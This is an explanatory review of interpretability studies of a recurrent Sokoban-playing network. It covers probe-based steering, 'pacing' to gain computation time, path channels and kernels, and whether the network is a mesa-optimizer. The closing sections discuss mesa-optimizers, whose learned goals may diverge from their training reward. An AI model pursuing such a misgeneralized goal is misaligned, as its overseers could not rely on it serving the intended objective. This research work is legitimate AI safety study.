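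On average, 49.3% of edits to a box's direction made the agent push the box in the new direction. Many of the failed edits would have made the level unsolvable, for example by putting a box against a wall that it would later need to leave. The success rate rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious dead end. The agent also tended to recover from edits. In a nearly empty level, it followed four imposed arrows, then worked out and took a shorter route once the edits stopped.

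Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

### Two groups, two results for the agent's path

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 250 million | 2 billion |
| Unseen ordinary levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Levels used for edits | 200 of each type, designed by hand | Sampled from the hard set |
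| Edits to a box's route that worked | 56–81% | 49.3% |
| Edits to the agent's route that worked | 90–99% | 7.1% |

Both groups found box arrows that predict the agent's play and can be used to steer it. The finding was replicated across two networks, but the replication is not fully independent because the papers share an author and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their probes from the other group's.

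The disagreement over the agent's route probably has several causes. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short route as "never", repeated the edit at every step, and used levels with only two sensible paths. In a hard level, the agent usually has to stand on a particular side of a box, so an edit that sends it elsewhere conflicts with the box arrows. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that box directions come first and the agent's path follows from them.

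The agent probes also differ. Bush and colleagues' probe predicts the direction from which the agent will step onto a square, while Taufeeque and colleagues' predicts the direction in which it will leave. Bush and colleagues tried both in their own network and found the approach direction easier to read from a single square, so Taufeeque and colleagues may have been editing a label that the network represents less directly. Running each group's edits on the other's network and levels would show how much each of these differences matters.

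### Pacing

The trained agent sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that it does this to get more ticks of computation before making an irreversible push. The agent loses 0.1 points per step in this version of the game, so a four-step circle reduces its score by 0.4 points. Ignoring discounting, which also penalizes delay, circling raises the expected score if it increases the chance of earning the 10-point finishing bonus by more than 4 percentage points.

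They collected 13,702 cycles from medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared cycles with ordinary steps taken at the same point in other episodes. The box arrows had an F1 score of 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at ordinary steps. The arrows then improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. This faster improvement may partly be because a worse plan has more room to improve.

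Two experiments that replace the pacing are more convincing. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In the second experiment, the researchers froze the agent just as it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least the next 30 steps, so in those levels the extra time mattered rather than the movement.

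They also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, the agent stood still more, while the total time it spent in cycles (including standing still) stayed roughly constant. The agent seems to delay for a certain amount of time, using whichever form of delay has the smallest penalty.

The network may pace without representing that it is doing so. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, against 13% for a probe that always predicts a cycle. A simpler possibility is that an unfinished plan produces no strong preference for any move, and training has shaped the agent to avoid harmful moves in that state.

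Thinking time helps the agent most in levels where greedy moves make the puzzle unsolvable. In levels that it solved only when given six thinking steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

### Larger levels

The recurrent layers can run on a board of any size because they use the same kernels at every square, but the 256-unit layer can't because it has separate weights for each location. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with probes that read the next move at each square and a simple rule that combines the readings into one action. They then tested the agent on a public collection of puzzles without retraining the recurrent layers.

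| Level size | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within 10×10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The network failed most levels larger than those it was trained on, but it solved some with three to four times the area, including one that took 128 thinking steps. These successes count against the idea that it memorized patterns for a fixed board. In a family of zigzag levels, where the right route is obvious but long, it solved every level up to 15×15 and none beyond, however long it was given to think.

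### Other networks and another game

The DRC's layout suits this kind of plan because it has a memory cell for every square and runs several ticks of computation per move. Bush and colleagues therefore trained other networks.

A DRC with one layer and nine ticks had readable arrows, and editing them redirected the agent. Thinking time raised its solve rate on medium levels by only 0.8 points, compared with 5.3 points for a DRC with nine layers and one tick. The nine-layer network's arrows were readable only in layers 6 to 9, and the researchers had to make the edits four times as strong.

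They also found arrows in a ResNet with 24 blocks, which has no memory and must rebuild any plan from scratch at each move. Probe scores rose until about the tenth block for box arrows and about the sixteenth for the agent's path, so the network may have worked out the pushes before the walking. The edits are harder to interpret because they worked very well in the first block, where the probes are less accurate. An edit with such a strong effect so near the input may make a route look blocked instead of changing a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also found box arrows in a smaller ResNet, with an F1 score of 84.5% when the probe read every layer at once but no more than 63.9% from any single layer. They found box arrows in DRC(1,1) too, which also paces and whose arrows are less reliable far ahead.

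In Mini Pacman, a maze game with food and ghosts, Bush and colleagues found little sign that a DRC(3,3) represents its path for the rest of the episode. After trying other labels, they could decode which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps, but they couldn't tell whether it also represents the directions it would move. They call these results very preliminary. They report no edits, so this evidence is only of the first grade.

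### Which definition of planning does it meet?

The DRC clearly meets Guez and colleagues' behavioral standard. It also meets a stricter one from Taufeeque and colleagues, who call a plan *causally represented* if a simple model can decode the agent's future actions from its activations and changing those activations changes the actions to match. The box arrows meet both conditions in two separately trained DRCs, which brings this evidence close to the fourth grade. This evidence also goes further than the evidence from Leela, where nobody has made the network represent a different future move and then play accordingly.

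Under the definition that Bush and colleagues use, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. There is good evidence that the Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is mostly pictures of arrows being revised, which a much simpler process could produce. If arrows fade wherever a push is impossible and other chains of arrows keep growing, the map will end up showing a route that works, even if the network never compared one plan with another.

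No one has shown that the agent searches, in the sense of generating several continuations and choosing the best. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate value estimates attached to different plans and found none. They also found that the number of thinking steps the agent needs for a level is only weakly related to the work a conventional search program needs to solve it. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. In a level they built, the agent tries endlessly to put two boxes on the same target, which a program that compared complete plans would not do.

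Probes can't show what makes an arrow appear or fade, because that depends on the kernels connecting one channel to another. Taufeeque and colleagues then examined those kernels in the same network in their 2025 paper.

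## How does the Sokoban network build and revise a plan?

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the DRC(3,3) from the group's earlier study to find out how the Sokoban agent produces and revises the plans that probes can decode. They presented a revised version at ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In their account, certain channels store a map of future moves. The kernels that connect these channels extend routes from boxes and targets, erase routes that run into walls, and select among those that remain.

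### What the 96 channels hold

The network has three layers of 32 channels each. The researchers watched every channel during play and managed to label 75 of the 96.

| Group | Channels | What an active square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of moves in two or more directions |
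| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent is about to move in the channel's direction |
| Next action, over the whole board | 4 | The same, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. A probe has to combine numbers from many channels, but a person can read a single path channel directly. The reader has to allow for some channels marking a move with a negative number instead of a positive one, and for most maps being shifted a square or two from the squares they describe.

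To check the labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the moves that followed. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activations, compared with 0.21 when the regression used only the objects. The combined channels reached 0.48. The unlabeled channels reached 0.40, compared with 0.16 without the future moves, so they seem to contain information about the plan that nobody has described yet.

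### Two moves from the same square

A single map of arrows doesn't work well when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, so the network uses separate channels for different times. Short-term channels mark moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels mark those roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead.

Suppose one box will move right across a square, and another will later move down from the same square. A long-term down channel marks the second move well in advance. Until the first box has passed, the short-term right channel is active at that square and sends a strong negative input to one of the short-term down channel's gates, which keeps the down channel inactive. Once the right channel is no longer active there, the gate opens and the down move transfers from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

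The encoder, the convolutional layers that process the board image, removes the right arrow. After each move, its kernels detect the new positions of the agent and boxes and add values of the opposite sign to the path channels. This erases the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

The network seems to carry its plan from tick to tick mainly through each layer's output, which the kernels take as input on the next tick, rather than through the cell state. Resetting the layers' outputs to their average at the start of every step left the agent unable to solve any levels, while doing the same to the cell state lowered the solve rate by 21.3%. Holding the forget gate at its average value lowered the solve rate by only 2.7%. Earlier probes could still find the plan in the cell state because the cell state and the layers' outputs look very similar.

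### Does the plan depend on these channels?

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next by erasing the memory of chosen channels. They ran the network on the previous frame with no earlier history, then copied the resulting activations into those channels. This keeps whatever the network can compute in a single step and removes information from earlier frames.

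| Memory erased in | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that the difference isn't just due to the number of channels, since memory in 37 path channels matters about four times as much as memory in the 37 others. But those others may still contain essential information that the network can recompute at every step, so the test doesn't show that they are unimportant.

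The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's move, and tried this on 10,000 moves. They counted an edit as a success if it could produce any of the alternative moves, as in the more generous count from their earlier study.

| Type of movement | Editing the labeled channels | Editing with the earlier probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent | 53.2% ± 2.1 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

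The agent-movement channels score low because they affect the agent's moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test also included box pushes. Repeating the test on walking moves alone would show whether this explains the whole shortfall.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a representation that predicts moves without causing them, because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's movement fit this conclusion. But calling the box probes "not causal" is too strong, because intervening with them redirected the agent almost as often as intervening on the channels did, and the margins of error overlap.

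### From the plan to a move

The weights suggest that the network plans the box's route first and derives the agent's route from it, as the group had proposed earlier. For example, one kernel copies a box-down channel into an agent-down channel and shifts it up by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. The agent-movement channels then extend their paths to connect the agent to the squares where it needs to push.

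Four next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, partly by subtracting the other directions. The network takes the maximum of each channel over the board and copies it to every square of four more channels, which the final layers read to choose the action. Edits to the first four channels succeeded 98.9% of the time, and edits to the second four succeeded 99.7%. High success rates are expected this close to the output, and they confirm how the network reads out its next move but not how it makes the plan.

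### How a path grows

The encoder starts the paths. It has no nonlinear steps, so its two convolutions and the one that follows are equivalent to a single 9×9 kernel for each gate and channel. Some of these kernels detect a box or target a few squares away in a particular direction, and they activate short path segments at boxes, targets and the agent.

Extension kernels then lengthen the segments. In a box-right channel, the forward kernel activates a square if the square to its left is active, and the backward kernel activates a square if the square to its right is active. In a corridor of six squares with a box on the first and a target on the sixth, the box needs right arrows on squares 1 to 5. If the encoder activates squares 1 and 5, one round of extension adds squares 2 and 4, and the next fills in square 3 from both sides.

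Other kernels connect channels for different directions, so that a path going down can turn right. These kernels are much weaker than the ones that extend a path in a straight line, so paths tend to continue straight until something stops them, such as a wall or the target.

In classical planning, a transition model gives the state that results from each action. The extension kernels contain part of one, because they encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, even though nobody trained the network to predict this.

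Each convolution can extend a path by only one square, but the network has channels for the same direction in several layers, so a path can grow by several squares in one step. In a 20×20 level, paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. Long routes need more ticks to connect, which helps explain why the agent benefits from thinking time.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) used probes to recover the future moves of newly trained recurrent Sokoban agents. At first, the probes recovered more of these moves from a four-layer network than from a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few steps. This result is consistent with paths growing by a limited distance per layer, but many other gradual processes would also produce it.

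The evidence from the weights is less clear than the corridor example, because the clean forward and backward patterns are averages over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels that connect box-down channels to each other, most did not show the ideal pattern. The average may still be a fair summary, because the network adds the kernels' contributions together, but most of these kernels must also be doing something that is missing from this account.

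### Backing out of a dead end

The researchers built a 20×20 level to show how the network abandons a route. The path that grows backward from the target reaches a junction where it can continue straight up or turn left. The kernels that extend a path straight are stronger than those that turn it, so the path goes up. It then has to turn, and runs into a wall.

In this network, the output gate can range from −1 to 1, and it becomes strongly negative at walls, which makes the path channel negative there. Extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value spreads back along the path towards the junction. There, the upward route weakens and the left turn replaces it. The new path then meets the one growing from the box, which gives the correct solution.

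To test this explanation, the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive. The network stopped backtracking and planned a route straight through the wall.

The paper also reports repeating the test on 512 levels, using cases where part of a plan lost more than half its activation in one step, just after the activation at a neighboring square turned negative. Making the neighboring activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. The paper attributes the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between directions and avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable.

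This is good evidence that negative values weaken neighboring parts of a plan, but changing a negative value to a positive one both removes the obstacle signal and adds support for the path. Setting it to zero would be a cleaner test. The experiment also used only cases that already looked like backtracking, so it doesn't show how many of the network's revisions happen this way.

Backtracking of this kind could produce many of the changes that Bush and colleagues saw in their maps of arrows, without the network comparing complete plans. When two routes both work, another mechanism must be involved.

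### Choosing between two equal routes

The researchers built another level in which a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down. The network, which runs three ticks per step, chooses between them in less than three steps.

| Tick | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | The encoder has made both routes visible, and the down and right channels are about equally active at the box |
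| 3–5 | Extension kernels lengthen both routes |
| 6 | Down wins at the box's square |
| 7–8 | The kernels finish extending the plan |

Down wins because the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square. Each direction's kernels strengthen its own activation and subtract from the others. As a simplified example, suppose that on each tick

new down = down + ½ (down − right)

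and the same rule applies to right. If down starts at 1.0 and right at 0.9, they become 1.05 and 0.85 after one tick and 1.75 and 0.15 after four. A small initial lead quickly becomes decisive. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so the network can store a later move without suppressing it.

When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is strong evidence that the network uses these kernels to choose between the routes. It reaches the third grade because it identifies the weights and shows the effect of removing them, but it comes from one specially built level.

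Down wins because its connection to itself happens to be slightly stronger than right's, which gives the network a built-in preference that breaks ties. This is harmless when the routes are equally good, but it means the network can choose a route that is no better than the alternative.

Taufeeque and colleagues then made the network choose a worse route. They set its starting activations to contain two unfinished paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, which had reached the target with a higher activation. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

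The network's usual preference for short routes therefore seems to arise because paths grow at a limited speed, so shorter ones normally connect first and then suppress the rest. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, and the longer route takes at least six more pushes, so an agent taking it would lose at least 0.6 more points. The activations that determined which route the network chose did not reflect this difference.

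### Making the paths reach further

The original network solves the backtracking level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. It fails at the larger sizes because activations in its path channels fade as a path grows, and the plan disappears after about 10 to 15 squares. The network trained only on 10×10 levels, so it never needed longer paths.

Based on this diagnosis, the researchers strengthened all the kernels that update the layers' hidden states by multiplying them by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved the backtracking level at sizes up to 40×40 and zigzag levels up to 25×25. Before the change, it had failed on all zigzag levels larger than 15×15.

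The size of the change matters because its effect compounds with each square. If each extension passes on 80% of the activation, only 3.5% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the rate to 96%, leaving 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so activations would grow as they spread.

The real network is more complicated, but it did become unstable with a factor of 1.4. In the 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop, the network couldn't backtrack, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. (The main text of the paper gives 1.4 as the factor for this level, but the appendix reports the success with 1.2 and the failure with 1.4.)

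Few explanations of trained agents have led to a repair that works in unfamiliar situations, so this is some of the best evidence for the account. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the extension kernels, because the successful edit also strengthened kernels for channels outside the plan. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, which suggests that weak path extension wasn't the whole problem.

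### Other training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structures in four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from a different random start. Labeling every channel by hand would have taken too long, so they used a program. It labeled a channel as a plan channel if the channel's activations ranked a random square with a particular future move above a random square without that move more than 95% of the time.

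All four networks had short-term and long-term channels, with 21 to 28 channels for box movement and 6 to 8 for agent movement. Their averaged extension kernels also had the forward and backward patterns. Most networks had the weight pattern in which each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others.

Finding the same structure in new networks makes it much less likely that the account describes an accident of one training run. The automatic labels are rough, however. They matched the hand labels for box and agent movement with an F1 score of only 73.7%, and they put 31 of the original network's channels in the box-movement group, compared with 20 in the hand-made inventory. The researchers report no ablations or edits in the new networks, so they replicated the structure but not its effect on behavior. All the networks have the same design, and other designs may learn a different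 algorithm.

Saved copies of the original network show that the competition between directions appeared early in training. The researchers measured it with

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where *self* is the average weight from a direction to itself and *cross* is the average weight between different directions. The score went from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training. The sudden jump is partly due to the formula, which gives +1 as soon as *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, even if both are tiny. The weights themselves continued to grow for much longer.

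*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a less conventional check on the findings of Bush and colleagues. A group of AI research agents studied a trained Sokoban agent to determine whether it forms plans, without access to those findings or the internet. On average, the research agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings, but they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

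This suggests that the plan representation is fairly easy to find, but the algorithm behind it is not. The language models' training data may have included descriptions of the original study. But another system built on one of the same models recovered only 6.1% of the findings, so memorization alone probably doesn't explain the result. Chung also co-wrote the original study, so the check is not fully independent.

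### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim more broadly that their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*. Its glossary defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies. A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the goal it optimizes for.

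Mesa-optimizers matter in AI safety because their goals may differ from the reward they were trained on, as in goal misgeneralization. Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP. A system that behaves competently meets it only if the system runs an internal search guided by an objective.

The word "agentic" distinguishes the Sokoban network from an earlier candidate for a learned optimizer. Other researchers had argued that transformers can learn to fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, which is a kind of optimization but doesn't involve acting in a world.

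The case that the Sokoban network plans is based on its similarity to a search program. The researchers list four components that a search algorithm needs, and the network has something like each of them.

| Component | Closest match in the network | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Maps of objects and future moves | A single representation of a future board, since the network plans for each box separately |
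| Transition model | Extension kernels | The effect of a move on the rest of the board |
| Heuristic for what to explore | A tendency to extend paths towards boxes and targets | An explanation of how it works |
| Value function | Strength of the path activations | An estimate of the reward that a plan would earn |

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q-function, like the one a deep Q-network learns. Targets add positive values and obstacles add negative ones. The kernels spread both along the paths, and the network selects the direction with the stronger activation. The activations influence which route the network keeps, but they don't measure the route's total length, as the experiment with the longer path showed.

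The researchers treat this as a harmless difference between the network's goal and its training reward. In their view, the reward penalizes every step, while the learned value function does not depend on plan length. They suggest that the value head may still account for length by counting the active squares in the path channels, but they have not confirmed this.

Alternatively, the network may have no objective for comparing plans. The glossary distinguishes a mesa-objective from a behavioral objective, which is what a system *appears* to be optimizing for. The Sokoban agent appears to prefer short routes, but this preference comes from the speed at which paths spread. Its other apparent goals could also come from spreading and suppression, without any part of the network scoring plans.

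A simpler network raises the same question. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an earlier project at FAR AI, the research group behind the Sokoban work, describes a network trained to draw the path between two points in a maze. The network seems to spread positive values from the two endpoints and negative values from dead ends until only the correct path remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" but says the range of goals it can pursue is too narrow for it to be very useful for studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network uses a similar process in a harder game, with actions and competition between routes. Anyone who accepts the maze network as an optimizer should also accept the Sokoban network, but many people would take the maze example as a sign that the definition of an optimizer is too broad.

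The researchers' own definitions also vary. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for an ICLR talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. The network arguably meets that definition, since training produced it and it works towards getting boxes onto targets. The slides also define search as considering many plans and picking the best according to some criterion. The network considers alternative routes for a box, which compete at individual squares, but nobody has shown that it compares complete plans for solving a level. Planning for each box separately would help explain why the agent can keep trying to put two boxes on the same target.

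The network's 21 unlabeled channels make it hard to tell whether it evaluates complete plans. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, some of which predict the next action almost perfectly. But accurate predictions don't prove that all the information takes that route. The researchers also say that the unlabeled channels are sometimes important and seem to play a larger role in difficult levels. They can't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes the whole plan. If the network does evaluate complete plans, the mechanism may be in the unlabeled channels, but they could equally contain a collection of rules of thumb.

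There seems to be no published reply to the 2025 claim. The closest discussion is in the comments on *Pacing Outside the Box: RNNs Learn to Plan in Sokoban*, a 2024 post in which the group had already called the network a mesa-optimizer. One commenter asked whether the network really used its extra thinking time to search, or just to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would, and pointed out that the original definition of a mesa-optimizer requires search. Another commenter had long considered the DRC one of the best examples of a mesa-optimizer. A co-author replied that it was a really good candidate, but that it remained to be seen how good.

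The later work partly answers the first commenter by showing that the extra ticks extend and revise routes the agent then follows. Whether this counts as search still depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract of the ICLR version than in the paper's discussion. There they describe the algorithm as "planning-like", say that the kernels represent part of a transition model, and do not mention mesa-optimizers.

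The evidence supports that more cautious description. The network builds routes, prunes them and selects among them, and researchers have traced some of the weights responsible. To show that it pursues an objective by searching, they would need to find the criterion it uses to rank complete plans. They could test this with levels where the route that connects first would block a second box, but one that connects later would let the agent finish. If the network consistently replaced the first route, tracing what suppressed it would show whether the network had evaluated the consequences for the whole level or only recognized a dangerous arrangement of boxes.
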